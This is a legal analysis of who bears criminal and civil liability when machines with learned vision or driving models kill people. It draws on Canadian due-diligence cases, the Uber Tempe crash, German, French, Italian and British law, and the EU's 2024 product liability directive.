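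Courts consider foreseeability when they assess the likelihood of harm and the accused's knowledge. Martin wrote that a company's inexperience might support a finding that it could not have foreseen the accident, which sounds more lenient than the Australian test of what a company ought reasonably to have known. But the *Gonder* list refers to the skill a court would expect, so a warehouse company that bought a robot arm and learned nothing about its camera should gain little from its ignorance.

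The argument about how specifically to describe the harm also matters much less in Ontario. An accused must show that it took reasonable steps to avoid the breach, and in Sudbury the breach was the missing fence and signaller. Ontario's factory regulations require a guard or other device that prevents access to dangerous moving parts. If prosecutors charged the warehouse company with breaking that rule, the company would have to explain why technicians could reach a powered arm, and whether anyone could have predicted the label "carton" would be secondary.

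### How Sudbury proved its defence

The trial judge had found in 2018 that, even if the city was an employer, it had exercised due diligence. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the case went back to the Ontario Superior Court, where Justice Dan Cornell reviewed that finding in 2024 using four questions that Martin had suggested.

The first was how much control the city had. Prosecutors argued it had "virtually outright control". The city kept a trailer at the project and had staff there every day, and its contract allowed it to suspend the work and dismiss incompetent workers. Cornell noted there was no evidence the city had ever used these powers, and he agreed with the trial judge that inspecting quality was different from controlling the site.

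He then asked whether the city had delegated the work because it lacked expertise. A city employee had testified that the city lacked the resources or capabilities to run such a project and paid more for a contractor that had them. The third question was whether the city had assessed the contractor's ability. According to the evidence, it had used Interpaving on about 40 projects in five years and required the company's workers to take safety training.

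Finally, the city had to show that it monitored the work. About two weeks before the death, a city employee had reported what the judgment calls "chaos in the intersection", and an Interpaving manager dealt with it. The city had also passed on complaints from the public and raised concerns about signs and access to crosswalks.

Cornell upheld the acquittal, and on 31 March 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to hear a further appeal, according to *Due Diligence Delivered*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The outcome is weaker as a precedent than it looks because the Ontario Superior Court of Justice could overturn the trial judge's findings only for a clear error that affected the result. A different trial judge might convict on similar facts. One could reasonably ask why the city, which had inspectors on site every day and could stop the work, did not insist on a fence.

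Courts may still apply the reasoning beyond construction. In a November 2025 case involving the Canadian National Railway, a federal judge cited the Supreme Court's decision on due diligence, as an extract on vLex's page for *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* shows.

### Buying a machine that the buyer cannot inspect

The warehouse company in the palletising example could not have found the arm's error by examining the model's weights. Its lawyers would cite Martin's point that an accused can only take steps within its control, then answer her four questions much as Sudbury did. The company had no say in how the developer trained the model. It hired an integrator because it lacked the expertise to build the line itself. The integrator's arm had passed 500 tests, and the line then ran for three months without trouble. The lawyers would argue that if a court convicted on those facts, no ordinary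 business could buy such a machine without risking conviction, even if the machine was less dangerous than the forklifts it replaced.

A prosecutor would reply that the company chose to buy the arm on those terms, and that agreeing to a contract that left it unable to check the arm was itself a failure to take care. In *Sault Ste. Marie* the court pointed out that a city can control its contractors through the contract, and the Supreme Court of Canada judges who sided with Martin repeated the point in 2023. A warehouse company can make a purchase conditional on seeing the error log, the test results and a description of the people in the test pictures. If the seller refuses, the company can buy a different arm or put up a fence.

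A company that cannot inspect a model can still test it. Suppose, as before, that the model misses 40% of crouching people. If the integrator had placed a realistic crouching dummy in the arm's path ten times, varying the position and the light, the chance of the arm stopping every time would have been 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, assuming that the tests were independent and that the model treated the dummy like a person. These tests would have taken a morning and would almost certainly have exposed an error that 500 tests with people walking and reaching had missed. Somebody would have had to think of testing for crouching, but the warehouse company was well placed to do so because its own technicians cleared the jams.

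Ontario's regulations may force a buyer to consider this before using the machine. A professional engineer must normally review certain safeguards that signal a machine to stop, such as light curtains and area scanners, and report in writing. A camera with a learned model would probably count as one of these safeguards. If the engineer reported that nobody could verify the model and the company used it anyway, the company would struggle to prove due diligence.

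The prosecutor has the better argument in the palletising example, because the company controlled nearly everything except the model. Sudbury had handed the site to Interpaving, whose crew decided when the grader moved, but the warehouse company ran the line itself and could have made it safe without knowing anything about the model's weights. Excusing the company merely because the arm was sealed would also favour buyers who asked for the least access.

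Lack of control is a more convincing excuse when no outside safeguard would work. A mobile robot that carries goods along a busy aisle cannot operate behind a fence, so its buyer has to rely on the model to detect people. The buyer can still limit the robot's speed and the weight of its load. A buyer that did so, obtained proper test results and read the error log should usually be able to prove due diligence even after a death.

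### The criminal route after Westray

The offence in the Sudbury case is regulatory. For a serious failure, Canadian prosecutors can instead use the Criminal Code, where the accused does not have to prove anything.

In May 1992 an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners. Prosecutors charged the company and two managers but won no convictions. Parliament responded with new provisions, which took effect in 2004. Section 217.1 of the Criminal Code now requires anyone who undertakes to direct how another person does work, or has the authority to do so, to take reasonable steps to prevent the work from causing bodily harm to that person or anyone else. Breaching this duty is not a crime by itself. The prosecutor must prove that the accused was criminally negligent, meaning that they showed wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety, and that this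 caused the death. The conduct must be a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done.

Section 22.1 sets out when an organisation is guilty of a crime of negligence. The prosecutor must prove two things:

1. One of the organisation's representatives committed the offence while acting within the scope of their authority, or several did things that would have amounted to the offence if one person had done them all.
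2. The senior officer responsible for that part of the organisation's activities, or its senior officers together, departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

Representatives include employees and contractors. Senior officers include people who set the organisation's policies or manage an important aspect of its activities.

Metron Construction's conviction shows that a company can be criminally liable through the conduct of a site supervisor. On Christmas Eve 2009, a suspended platform outside a Toronto apartment tower broke apart with six men on it and lifelines for only two. Four died, including the site supervisor, who had let everyone board. Metron pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death, on the basis that the supervisor was a senior officer. The trial judge fined it C$200,000, and in 2013 the Court of Appeal raised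 the fine to C$750,000. A court later sentenced the project manager to three and a half years in prison.

The platform also had a design defect that the men on it did not know about. The defect did not excuse Metron, because enough lifelines would have protected the men whatever made the platform break. Leaving out a light curtain is a similar failure, although much less obviously reckless than sending six men up with two lifelines.

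Martin left control for the accused to raise in a regulatory case, but for the criminal offence the prosecutor must prove under section 217.1 that the accused directed the work or had authority to direct it. The warehouse company and its shift supervisor plainly had that authority, while the developer directed nobody in the warehouse. The integrator told technicians in its manual when they could go in, so a prosecutor might argue that it had undertaken to direct them, though this would be a novel use of the section.

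On the facts of the example, a court should not convict the warehouse company of criminal negligence, for much the same reasons as under Britain's corporate manslaughter law. If the supervisor had ignored reports of near misses, prosecutors would have a real case, and they could combine the supervisor's conduct with that of a manager who had refused to pay for a light curtain. The company's guilt would then depend on whether the supervisor or the manager was a senior officer, and Metron suggests that a person in charge of a single site can be one.

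## The Uber test car death: criminal negligence of individuals

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian, as the road grader in Sudbury had. Canadian prosecutors charged the two organisations behind the Sudbury road works, but Arizona prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee who sat in the driver's seat to monitor the car.

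Elaine Herzberg was not at work when the car killed her, but her death is closer to the palletising example than any known workplace death, because the car's software had to decide what kind of object was in front of it and got the answer wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, used Uber's records to reconstruct what the software did almost moment by moment. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) does not specify which parts of the software Uber had trained on data, but it describes machine learning as a normal part of developing such systems. Developers of self-driving cars generally train the part that recognises objects.

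### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit four-lane road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph. Its software gave each object a label ("vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other"). The software then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and an assumed goal typical for that label, such as continuing along a lane.

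| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
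| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road, and treated her as a newly detected object. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

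The car then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this pause, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software calculated that even its hardest permitted braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed the car not to brake hard in that situation, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and no sensor had reported a fault.

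### Learned error and human choices

The wrong labels are the part of the accident that resembles the palletising arm's mistake. The NTSB gives two explanations for them that don't quite agree. It first attributes them to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Later it says that the software could recognise pedestrians but would not assume that one away from a crosswalk intended to cross. The later explanation fits better with the report's technical description, in which the software could predict a crossing anywhere if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. On that reading, the car failed to recognise the pedestrian consistently, and its designers had separately made no allowance for jaywalking, which is common.

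Several decisions by people at Uber turned the recognition error into a fatal one. The company reversed those decisions before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| A new label erased an object's earlier positions | The software keeps the earlier positions |
| The software never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross | It treats crossing as a possible goal |
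| The car waited a second before emergency braking | It brakes at once |
| The car did not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable | It brakes to reduce the impact |
| Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | Volvo's system stays on |
| One operator sat in each car | Two operators sit in each car |

Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better recognition and how much from the other changes.

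Volvo's simulation is more useful because it concerns a safeguard that was already in the car. The factory system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but when the British centre Thatcham Research tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber had switched the system off because its own radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes could not prioritise one set of commands over another. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on the brakes.

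The one-second pause probably mattered less than it seems to. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second, or 43 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but had to build up to that level so gradually that braking at once would have reduced the impact only to about 35 mph. Uber later let the software apply the brakes four times as sharply. Under that limit, the car would have reached full permitted braking after 0.35 seconds, with 15.7 metres left and a speed of 18.1 metres per second, and the speed at impact would have been

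√(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) ≈ 10.4 metres per second

or 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the pause and the limit on braking have to be judged together.

None of these safeguards required anyone to predict that the software would label a woman with a bicycle "vehicle". The NTSB said that pedestrians crossing between junctions "should be an anticipated safety risk", and Uber had anticipated them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to watch for jaywalkers. A court could treat that training as evidence that the company had foreseen what people would do, as Judge Jarbou did with the wall between the robot zones in Michigan.

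### Vasquez and her employer

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Streaming service records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash or at least reduce the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

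It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. People watch a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

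The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the decision on charges to another county because of the conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, but recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. She returned the case to the first county.

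Arizona's law on companies may explain Polk's conclusion. A company there can generally commit a felony such as negligent homicide only if it fails in a specific legal duty, or if its directors or senior managers engaged in, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Vasquez was neither a director nor a senior manager, so her carelessness would not count as Uber's. The state had also imposed almost no specific duties on companies that tested cars with a person inside, so prosecutors would have had to show that senior managers recklessly tolerated inattentive operators or a dangerous design. The 18 phone violations would have been some evidence of this, but the NTSB did not publish its findings until eight months after Polk's letter.

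A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Arizona this means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, and it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. She received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. One of her lawyers said that putting her in the car alone had made an accident inevitable. The British judges reasoned similarly about Andrew Winterton's trench.

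Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she was looking at or whether Uber's decisions should have reduced her responsibility. The case is therefore weak authority for holding whoever monitors a learned machine responsible for its mistakes. It does show that an employee is easier to prosecute than a company, because a video of a distracted employee needs little explanation, while Uber's decisions were made by many people over many months. Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only partly, because she could have prevented the death, although she had no say in whether the car would brake for itself or warn her in time.

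Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on terms that neither side revealed (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*), so no civil court ruled on whether the software was defective. Federal law would have kept the NTSB's report out of a trial for damages. If the same design had killed Vasquez, her family would probably have been limited to workers' compensation from Uber.

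### The death at Volkswagen

On 29 June 2015, a robot killed a contractor aged 21 or 22 at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany. He was helping to install it on a new production line for electric motors when it grabbed him and crushed his chest against a metal plate. His colleagues were standing outside the robot's working area. According to The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015), the robot belonged to his employer, a firm from Saxony, which had not yet handed it over to Volkswagen.

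Nothing suggests that this robot had a learned controller. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the death with a note that the robot had no link to AI. Automobilwoche, a German trade newspaper, reported that the robot was not one of Volkswagen's new generation of robots.

Volkswagen initially concluded that human error was to blame, while prosecutors considered whether to bring charges and against whom, according to Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*. WTVR's *Car assembly line robot kills worker in Germany* (2015) quoted the prosecutors' office as saying that such an inquiry is routine after an unnatural death. There seems to be no public report of how the inquiry ended, or of any charge.

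Prosecutors could not have charged Volkswagen or the installer with a crime, because German criminal law applies only to human beings. They would have had to identify a person, such as whoever switched the robot on or planned the installation, and prove that this person's negligence caused the death. The offence, negligent homicide, carries up to five years in prison.

German authorities can fine a company for a regulatory offence, including a failure to supervise its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Germany’s Bosch fined $100 million over diesel scandal* (2019) reports one such fine, of €90 million. Only €2 million of it was punishment, and the rest took away what Bosch had gained. The punitive part is capped at €10 million, or €5 million if the underlying crime was negligent. A company that saved a few thousand euros by leaving out a light curtain has little gain to take away, so a fine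 over a worker's death would usually be far smaller than Bosch's.

### When an engineer is criminally negligent

A legal system that can punish only people has to decide when someone who designed or trained a machine was negligent. Arizona prosecutors did not charge any of Uber's engineers. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo considers this typical. Bo thinks the law tends to focus first on the users of autonomous systems and seldom on the people who programmed them.

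Bo proposes holding a programmer criminally responsible only if the programmer was able to understand and foresee the risk, and the risk that materialised falls within the programmer's "functional obligations". An engineer whose job was to predict the paths of pedestrians, and who left out jaywalking, would plausibly meet both conditions, because the risk was well known and dealing with it was part of the job. An engineer who worked only on the radar would meet neither condition.

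The threshold is harder to apply to trained models. Bo suggests that programmers might be responsible for a badly designed algorithm, but arguably could not foresee an accident that resulted from wrongly labelled training data. As a general rule, that seems too generous to programmers. Large sets of labelled pictures nearly always contain mistakes, and developers check samples because they know this. It would be better to ask whether checking the data was part of the engineer's job. In the palletising example, the labels were correct but pictures of crouching people were missing, so the relevant person is whoever decided what to collect. That may be one engineer at a small developer, but at a large one it may be a manager who set the budget, a contractor who took the photographs and a tester who approved the results.

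*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) takes a broader view of foresight. It compares the operator of an unpredictable robot to a zoo director who lets a tiger into the street. The director cannot avoid blame by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because everybody knows they are dangerous. By the same reasoning, people who put a machine that learns among workers can foresee that it will sometimes behave badly, even if they cannot predict how.

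Taken alone, that argument would make almost every accident with a learned machine foreseeable. Those who made it saw this problem and suggested that once society accepts such machines for their benefits, criminal law should tolerate the harm that remains after their makers have taken proper care in designing, testing and monitoring them. Most of the dispute would then be about what proper care requires, and the precise description of the harm would matter less. The British and Australian safety statutes take a similar approach.

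Uber would have had trouble showing that it took proper care, since it removed a working safeguard without fully replacing it. The palletising developer's engineers would face much less legal risk if the company had warned buyers never to rely on the model alone than if it had advertised the model as a replacement for a fence.

German courts have also convicted managers when nobody could explain how a product caused harm. In the leather spray case of 1990, customers had developed breathing problems, some life-threatening, after using a shoe-care product, and scientists could not identify the ingredient responsible. The Federal Court of Justice held that it was enough to rule out other causes, and upheld convictions of managers who had decided against a recall after receiving reports of injuries. The same reasoning could apply to a developer's managers who kept selling a vision model after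 several near misses, even if no expert could trace those misses to particular weights. It would not help a prosecutor much with a first accident, because the managers would have had no earlier reports to act on.

The degree of carelessness that prosecutors must prove also varies. Ordinary negligence can be enough in Germany. American states normally require a gross departure from reasonable care, and in England the decision in *Rose* may protect an engineer who carelessly failed to run the test that would have revealed the danger. An engineer might therefore be guilty of a crime in Germany for missing pictures that would not make him guilty in Arizona or England.

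Even under the German standard, it can be hard to single out one person when each safeguard depended on another. In Uber's car, the pause in braking relied on an attentive operator. The managers who removed the second operator relied on a simpler tablet that let one person do both jobs. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking was safer if Uber's software worked well. Each decision might look defensible to someone who assumed the others were sound, and it is unclear whether anyone was checking them all. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads.

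### The responsibility gap and corporate punishment

In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend traces the responsibility gap to two causes. Many people and companies contribute to a machine, so it is hard to find the source of a fault and harder to find a person who was to blame for it. Some machines also continue to learn, and can then do things their makers, however careful, could not predict or fully explain.

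The Tempe case is good evidence of the first cause and weak evidence of the second. The car's labels were surprising, but the NTSB could identify the decisions that made them fatal, and Uber could change those decisions within nine months. No rule combined those decisions into one offence. Even an unpredictable machine would not create a complete gap, because somebody would still have decided to run it next to people without an independent safeguard. A real gap exists only if the makers and users took every reasonable precaution and the machine still killed someone. Such cases will occur, but they don't obviously call for punishment, any more than a death from a rare side effect of a properly tested medicine does.

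Some scholars would fill the gap by punishing the machine. Simmler and Markwalder argue that society attributes guilt to whoever disappoints its expectations, and that people may one day have such expectations of robots. Weigend accepts that nobody can rule this out for the future, but rejects it for today's machines. A robot cannot make free decisions, compensate a family or feel punished. Engineers can retrain a robot after an accident without a court convicting it.

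Weigend thinks it possible in principle to hold a company responsible for harm caused by robots that it controls and that operate for its benefit. When a defective car kills someone, it may be clear that something went wrong in design or testing but impossible to say who was at fault. If the company itself is liable, it has a reason to select, train and supervise its people properly. Unlike robots, companies can also change how they work and compensate victims.

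A company can be guilty under two main theories. Under the first, its leaders' crimes count as its own. Under the second, it is guilty because it organised itself badly. Austria's statute uses elements of both. A company is liable there if a manager commits the offence, or if an employee commits it and management could have prevented it, or made it much harder, by taking due care. The second theory is more useful when the machine learns, because the first requires prosecutors to find a guilty person, which is difficult in such cases. South Korea's law on chief executives also punishes bad organisation, but the penalty is prison for an individual.

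German critics object that a company cannot act or make moral judgments, and that a fine falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Germany nearly adopted a partly criminal system for companies, but the draft law failed in 2021 because the governing coalition disagreed about it. Weigend concedes much to the critics and calls corporate criminal liability a product of "crime-preventive pragmatism" more than of consistent theory. The complaint about innocent shareholders seems weaker, because they also lose money when a company pays damages or regulatory fines, and they share the savings when it leaves out a safeguard. Employees have a better grievance, since they may lose their jobs over decisions they had no part in.

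Mukherjee and Chang argued in 2026 that enterprises should pay for harm from adaptive AI regardless of fault. But after the Tempe crash, Herzberg's family reached a settlement in less than two weeks, so payment was not their difficulty. A no-fault scheme would not have changed the imbalance between Vasquez and Uber. Mukherjee and Chang could rightly answer that settlements like this depend on a rich company with a reputation to protect, and that a family facing a bankrupt developer would need their scheme more.

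Dickinson, who trusts the existing general laws, has to explain why those laws reached only the least powerful person involved. One possible reply is that the obstacle in Arizona was an old rule about when a company commits a felony, which has nothing to do with AI. A legislature could change that rule for all companies, as Britain did in 2007, without writing a statute about self-driving cars. I find that reply fairly convincing for criminal law, but less so for what the person in the driver's seat is supposed to do, on which lawmakers in Britain and France have written specific rules.

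### Laws that decide in advance who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a regulator to authorise a car to drive itself if it is safe enough to do so without human monitoring. While the car is in control, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of offences that arise from how it drives. A company must take responsibility for the car's behaviour, and the regulator can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The government aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

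The Act would not have protected someone like Vasquez. Its immunity covers people in authorised cars, and an experimental car that needs an attentive safety driver is not authorised, so the test operator remains under the ordinary law. The Act also creates no new homicide offence for the company. It relies on corporate manslaughter law, those regulatory penalties and the offence of withholding or falsifying safety information, which carries up to 14 years in prison if the danger concerned later leads to a death or serious injury.

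It is often easier to prove that a company concealed something than that it caused a death. In November 2024 Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, admitted giving American regulators a false report about a car that had dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. But an offence about information has a weakness similar to the one in *Rose*, because a company that never ran a test has no bad result to conceal. Britain reduces this problem by requiring evidence of safety before it authorises a car. The palletising arm's ability to recognise people needs no equivalent authorisation.

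Of these countries, only France has a rule that closely fits the Tempe crash. Since 2019, a company that holds a test permit can be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury if its test car kills or hurts someone while the automated system is driving and the company was at fault in how it used the system. Rules in force since September 2022 place similar liability on the manufacturer of an automated car sold to the public. In both cases, the driver is free of criminal liability only while the system operates within its conditions of use and has not signalled the driver to take over. Vasquez might still have faced charges in France, since Uber's system depended on constant supervision, but prosecutors would also have had a clear legal basis for charging Uber.

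French law also treats companies more strictly than individuals. A company can commit involuntary homicide through ordinary carelessness, but a person who contributed only indirectly, as most engineers would, is guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed others to a particularly serious risk they could not have been unaware of. This seems sensible for machines that learn, because it directs prosecutors towards the company when many small mistakes combine, and still lets them charge an engineer who knew that the model missed crouching people and said nothing.

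In a 2021 report on criminal liability for robots and AI, the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, considered an approach less specific to cars. It would borrow from Singapore's workplace-safety law and require designated companies to take all reasonably practicable measures to prevent harm. Prosecutors would then not have to trace a learned error to one careless engineer. The approach would add little in the technician's case, where such duties often apply already, but it would extend them to somebody like Herzberg, who was not an employee. It remains a proposal, and it does not settle which company should have the duty when four companies built the machine.

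Italy plans to go further. Law 132 of September 2025 instructed the government to write new offences for people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt safety measures when they make, sell or professionally use AI systems, if the failure puts life or safety in concrete danger. As in Queensland, the offences would not require anyone to be hurt. The government must also clarify when individuals and companies are responsible for offences involving AI, taking into account how much control the accused actually had. It had 12 months from 10 October 2025 to issue the decrees, and it is unclear whether any decree on criminal responsibility was in force by early December 2026.

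For now, an Italian prosecutor would charge individuals over the technician's death with ordinary negligent homicide. Italian companies are already liable when someone commits that offence for their benefit by breaking workplace-safety rules, with fines of up to about €1.5 million and possible bans on some kinds of business. The new test of actual control could matter most for the person watching the machine. Vasquez could have braked at any moment, so a court might find that she had control. Her lawyers would answer that the software detected a hazard and waited a second without alerting her, and that only Uber could have changed that.

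## The European Union's 2024 product liability directive

Even if prosecutors in Germany or Italy find nobody to charge, the technician's family can seek damages from the companies that built the arm. From 9 December 2026, new rules on strict product liability apply to such claims in every member state under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and has provisions specifically about machines that learn. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts without binding them, appear in the version that the Parliament and the Council adopted, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

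### Which machines the new rules cover

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products sold before that date, so neither directive covered a machine first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The applicable rules depend on when a robot reached the market, not on when the accident happened. Every robot already at work in early December 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it kills someone in 2030. EU product law applies to each item individually, so two identical arms could fall under different rules if one reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. The 1985 rules also impose strict liability, but they do not mention software and contain no presumptions of defect or duties to disclose evidence.

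An old arm can become part of a new product. If an integrator builds an arm from 2025 into a line that first runs in 2027, the line is probably a new machine with the integrator as its manufacturer. A substantial modification has the same effect. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, warns that "any substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. That seems too broad for updates. According to the recitals, a software update makes a new product only if it is a substantial modification, which roughly means that it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen and increases the danger.

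### The companies a family can sue

The definition of a product now includes software, however it is supplied. The recitals include AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. They exclude information and "the mere source code of software", but the palletising developer should fail if it argues on that basis that its weights are only a list of numbers. The recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage when it runs, and the weights did so in the warehouse. A developer that released its model free of charge outside any business activity would be exempt, but a manufacturer that built the model into its robot arm would be liable for the model's defects.

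In the palletising example, the family could sue:

- the manufacturer of the arm, including for defects in the model inside it
- the developer, as the maker of a defective component
- the integrator, as the manufacturer of the finished line
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU
- a distributor, if nobody in the EU higher up the chain can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month

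Each liable company can be required to pay the full amount and then seek contributions from the others. In Michigan, the family would have to collect each company's share separately and would lose the employer's share. A small software company may agree by contract with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not pass a claim back to it. Such an agreement could matter a good deal to a firm that only trains cameras to recognise cartons, but it would not reduce what the family receives.

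The developer also has a defence, because the maker of a component is not liable if the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. The developer would argue that its model had a known error rate and that other companies chose to rely on it without a fence. That argument would be good if the developer had warned against using the model as the only safeguard, but poor if it had sold the model as a substitute for a fence.

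The employer is not normally a defendant under the directive, but the directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a machine without the original maker's consent and puts it back into service. A warehouse company that retrained the model on its own pictures might therefore count as a manufacturer. In Germany, it would then rely on the rule that protects employers from most claims over workplace accidents. The directive forbids national law from excluding liability to the injured person, but under its recitals it does not affect social security schemes, and it is unclear which would prevail. The American AI LEAD Act would create much the same problem for employers that use AI systems.

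### What makes the arm defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect. The family does not have to propose a better design, although many American states would require it to.

Many of the circumstances that the court must consider favour the technician's family. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which includes mistakes by a machine user who loses concentration, and the technician made no mistake. Another is whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a model meant to stop an arm from hitting people is similar. A warning in the manual that the camera sometimes misses people alone would not make a defective arm safe.

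The court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. According to the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This removes much of the responsibility gap for compensation, because the manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by showing that it did not expect the behaviour. A model with frozen weights does not learn after the sale, so the family would rely on the other circumstances the court considers.

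The manufacturer's best argument is that no detector is perfect. This might persuade judges if the detector's miss rate were one in 10 million, but at one in 1,000 it would persuade few of them, since the integrator designed the line for people to walk up to the arm. The directive has no numerical threshold, and courts will have to decide whether to judge a model by its overall record or by how it handled the situation in which somebody died. If they look only at the overall record, a model that fails to detect crouching people could still pass if people seldom crouched.

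If a later version of the model recognises crouching people, that could help to show what the developer might have achieved, but it would not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

Proof from one case may help families in others. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a series of pacemakers has a potential fault, a court could treat each device in the series as defective without showing that it had the fault. The directive's recitals adopt this rule. All copies of a frozen model have identical weights, so once one family proves the model defective, another family whose relative died beside the same type of arm would have a strong argument that it need not prove the defect again.

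### Getting the evidence

The family starts with very little evidence, because the developer has the training pictures and test results, the integrator has the records of its 500 test runs, and the employer has the error log. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court must order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the evidence in an understandable form. Under the recitals, disclosure also covers documents that a defendant has to create by compiling what it already has. The developer might therefore have to produce a table of the postures in its training pictures instead of handing over a million photographs.

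It is less certain that a court could make the developer run a new test, such as putting the picture from the day of the accident through the model 1,000 times with small changes. Such a test goes beyond compiling existing evidence, although a court's own expert might run it if the developer had to disclose the model's weights. The directive also does not give the family a right to evidence held by someone who is not a defendant, so the employer's error log, which may be the best record of near misses, would be available only under national rules.

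Countries are also carrying out the disclosure rules differently. Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order a defendant to compile new documents, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Finland's would only let courts decide how a defendant presents existing evidence, and they could not enforce such an order with fines. A Finnish family might therefore receive the million photographs without any new document compiled from them.

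### Presumptions of defect and causation

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect in three situations, unless the defendant disproves it:

1. The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that injured the victim.
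3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

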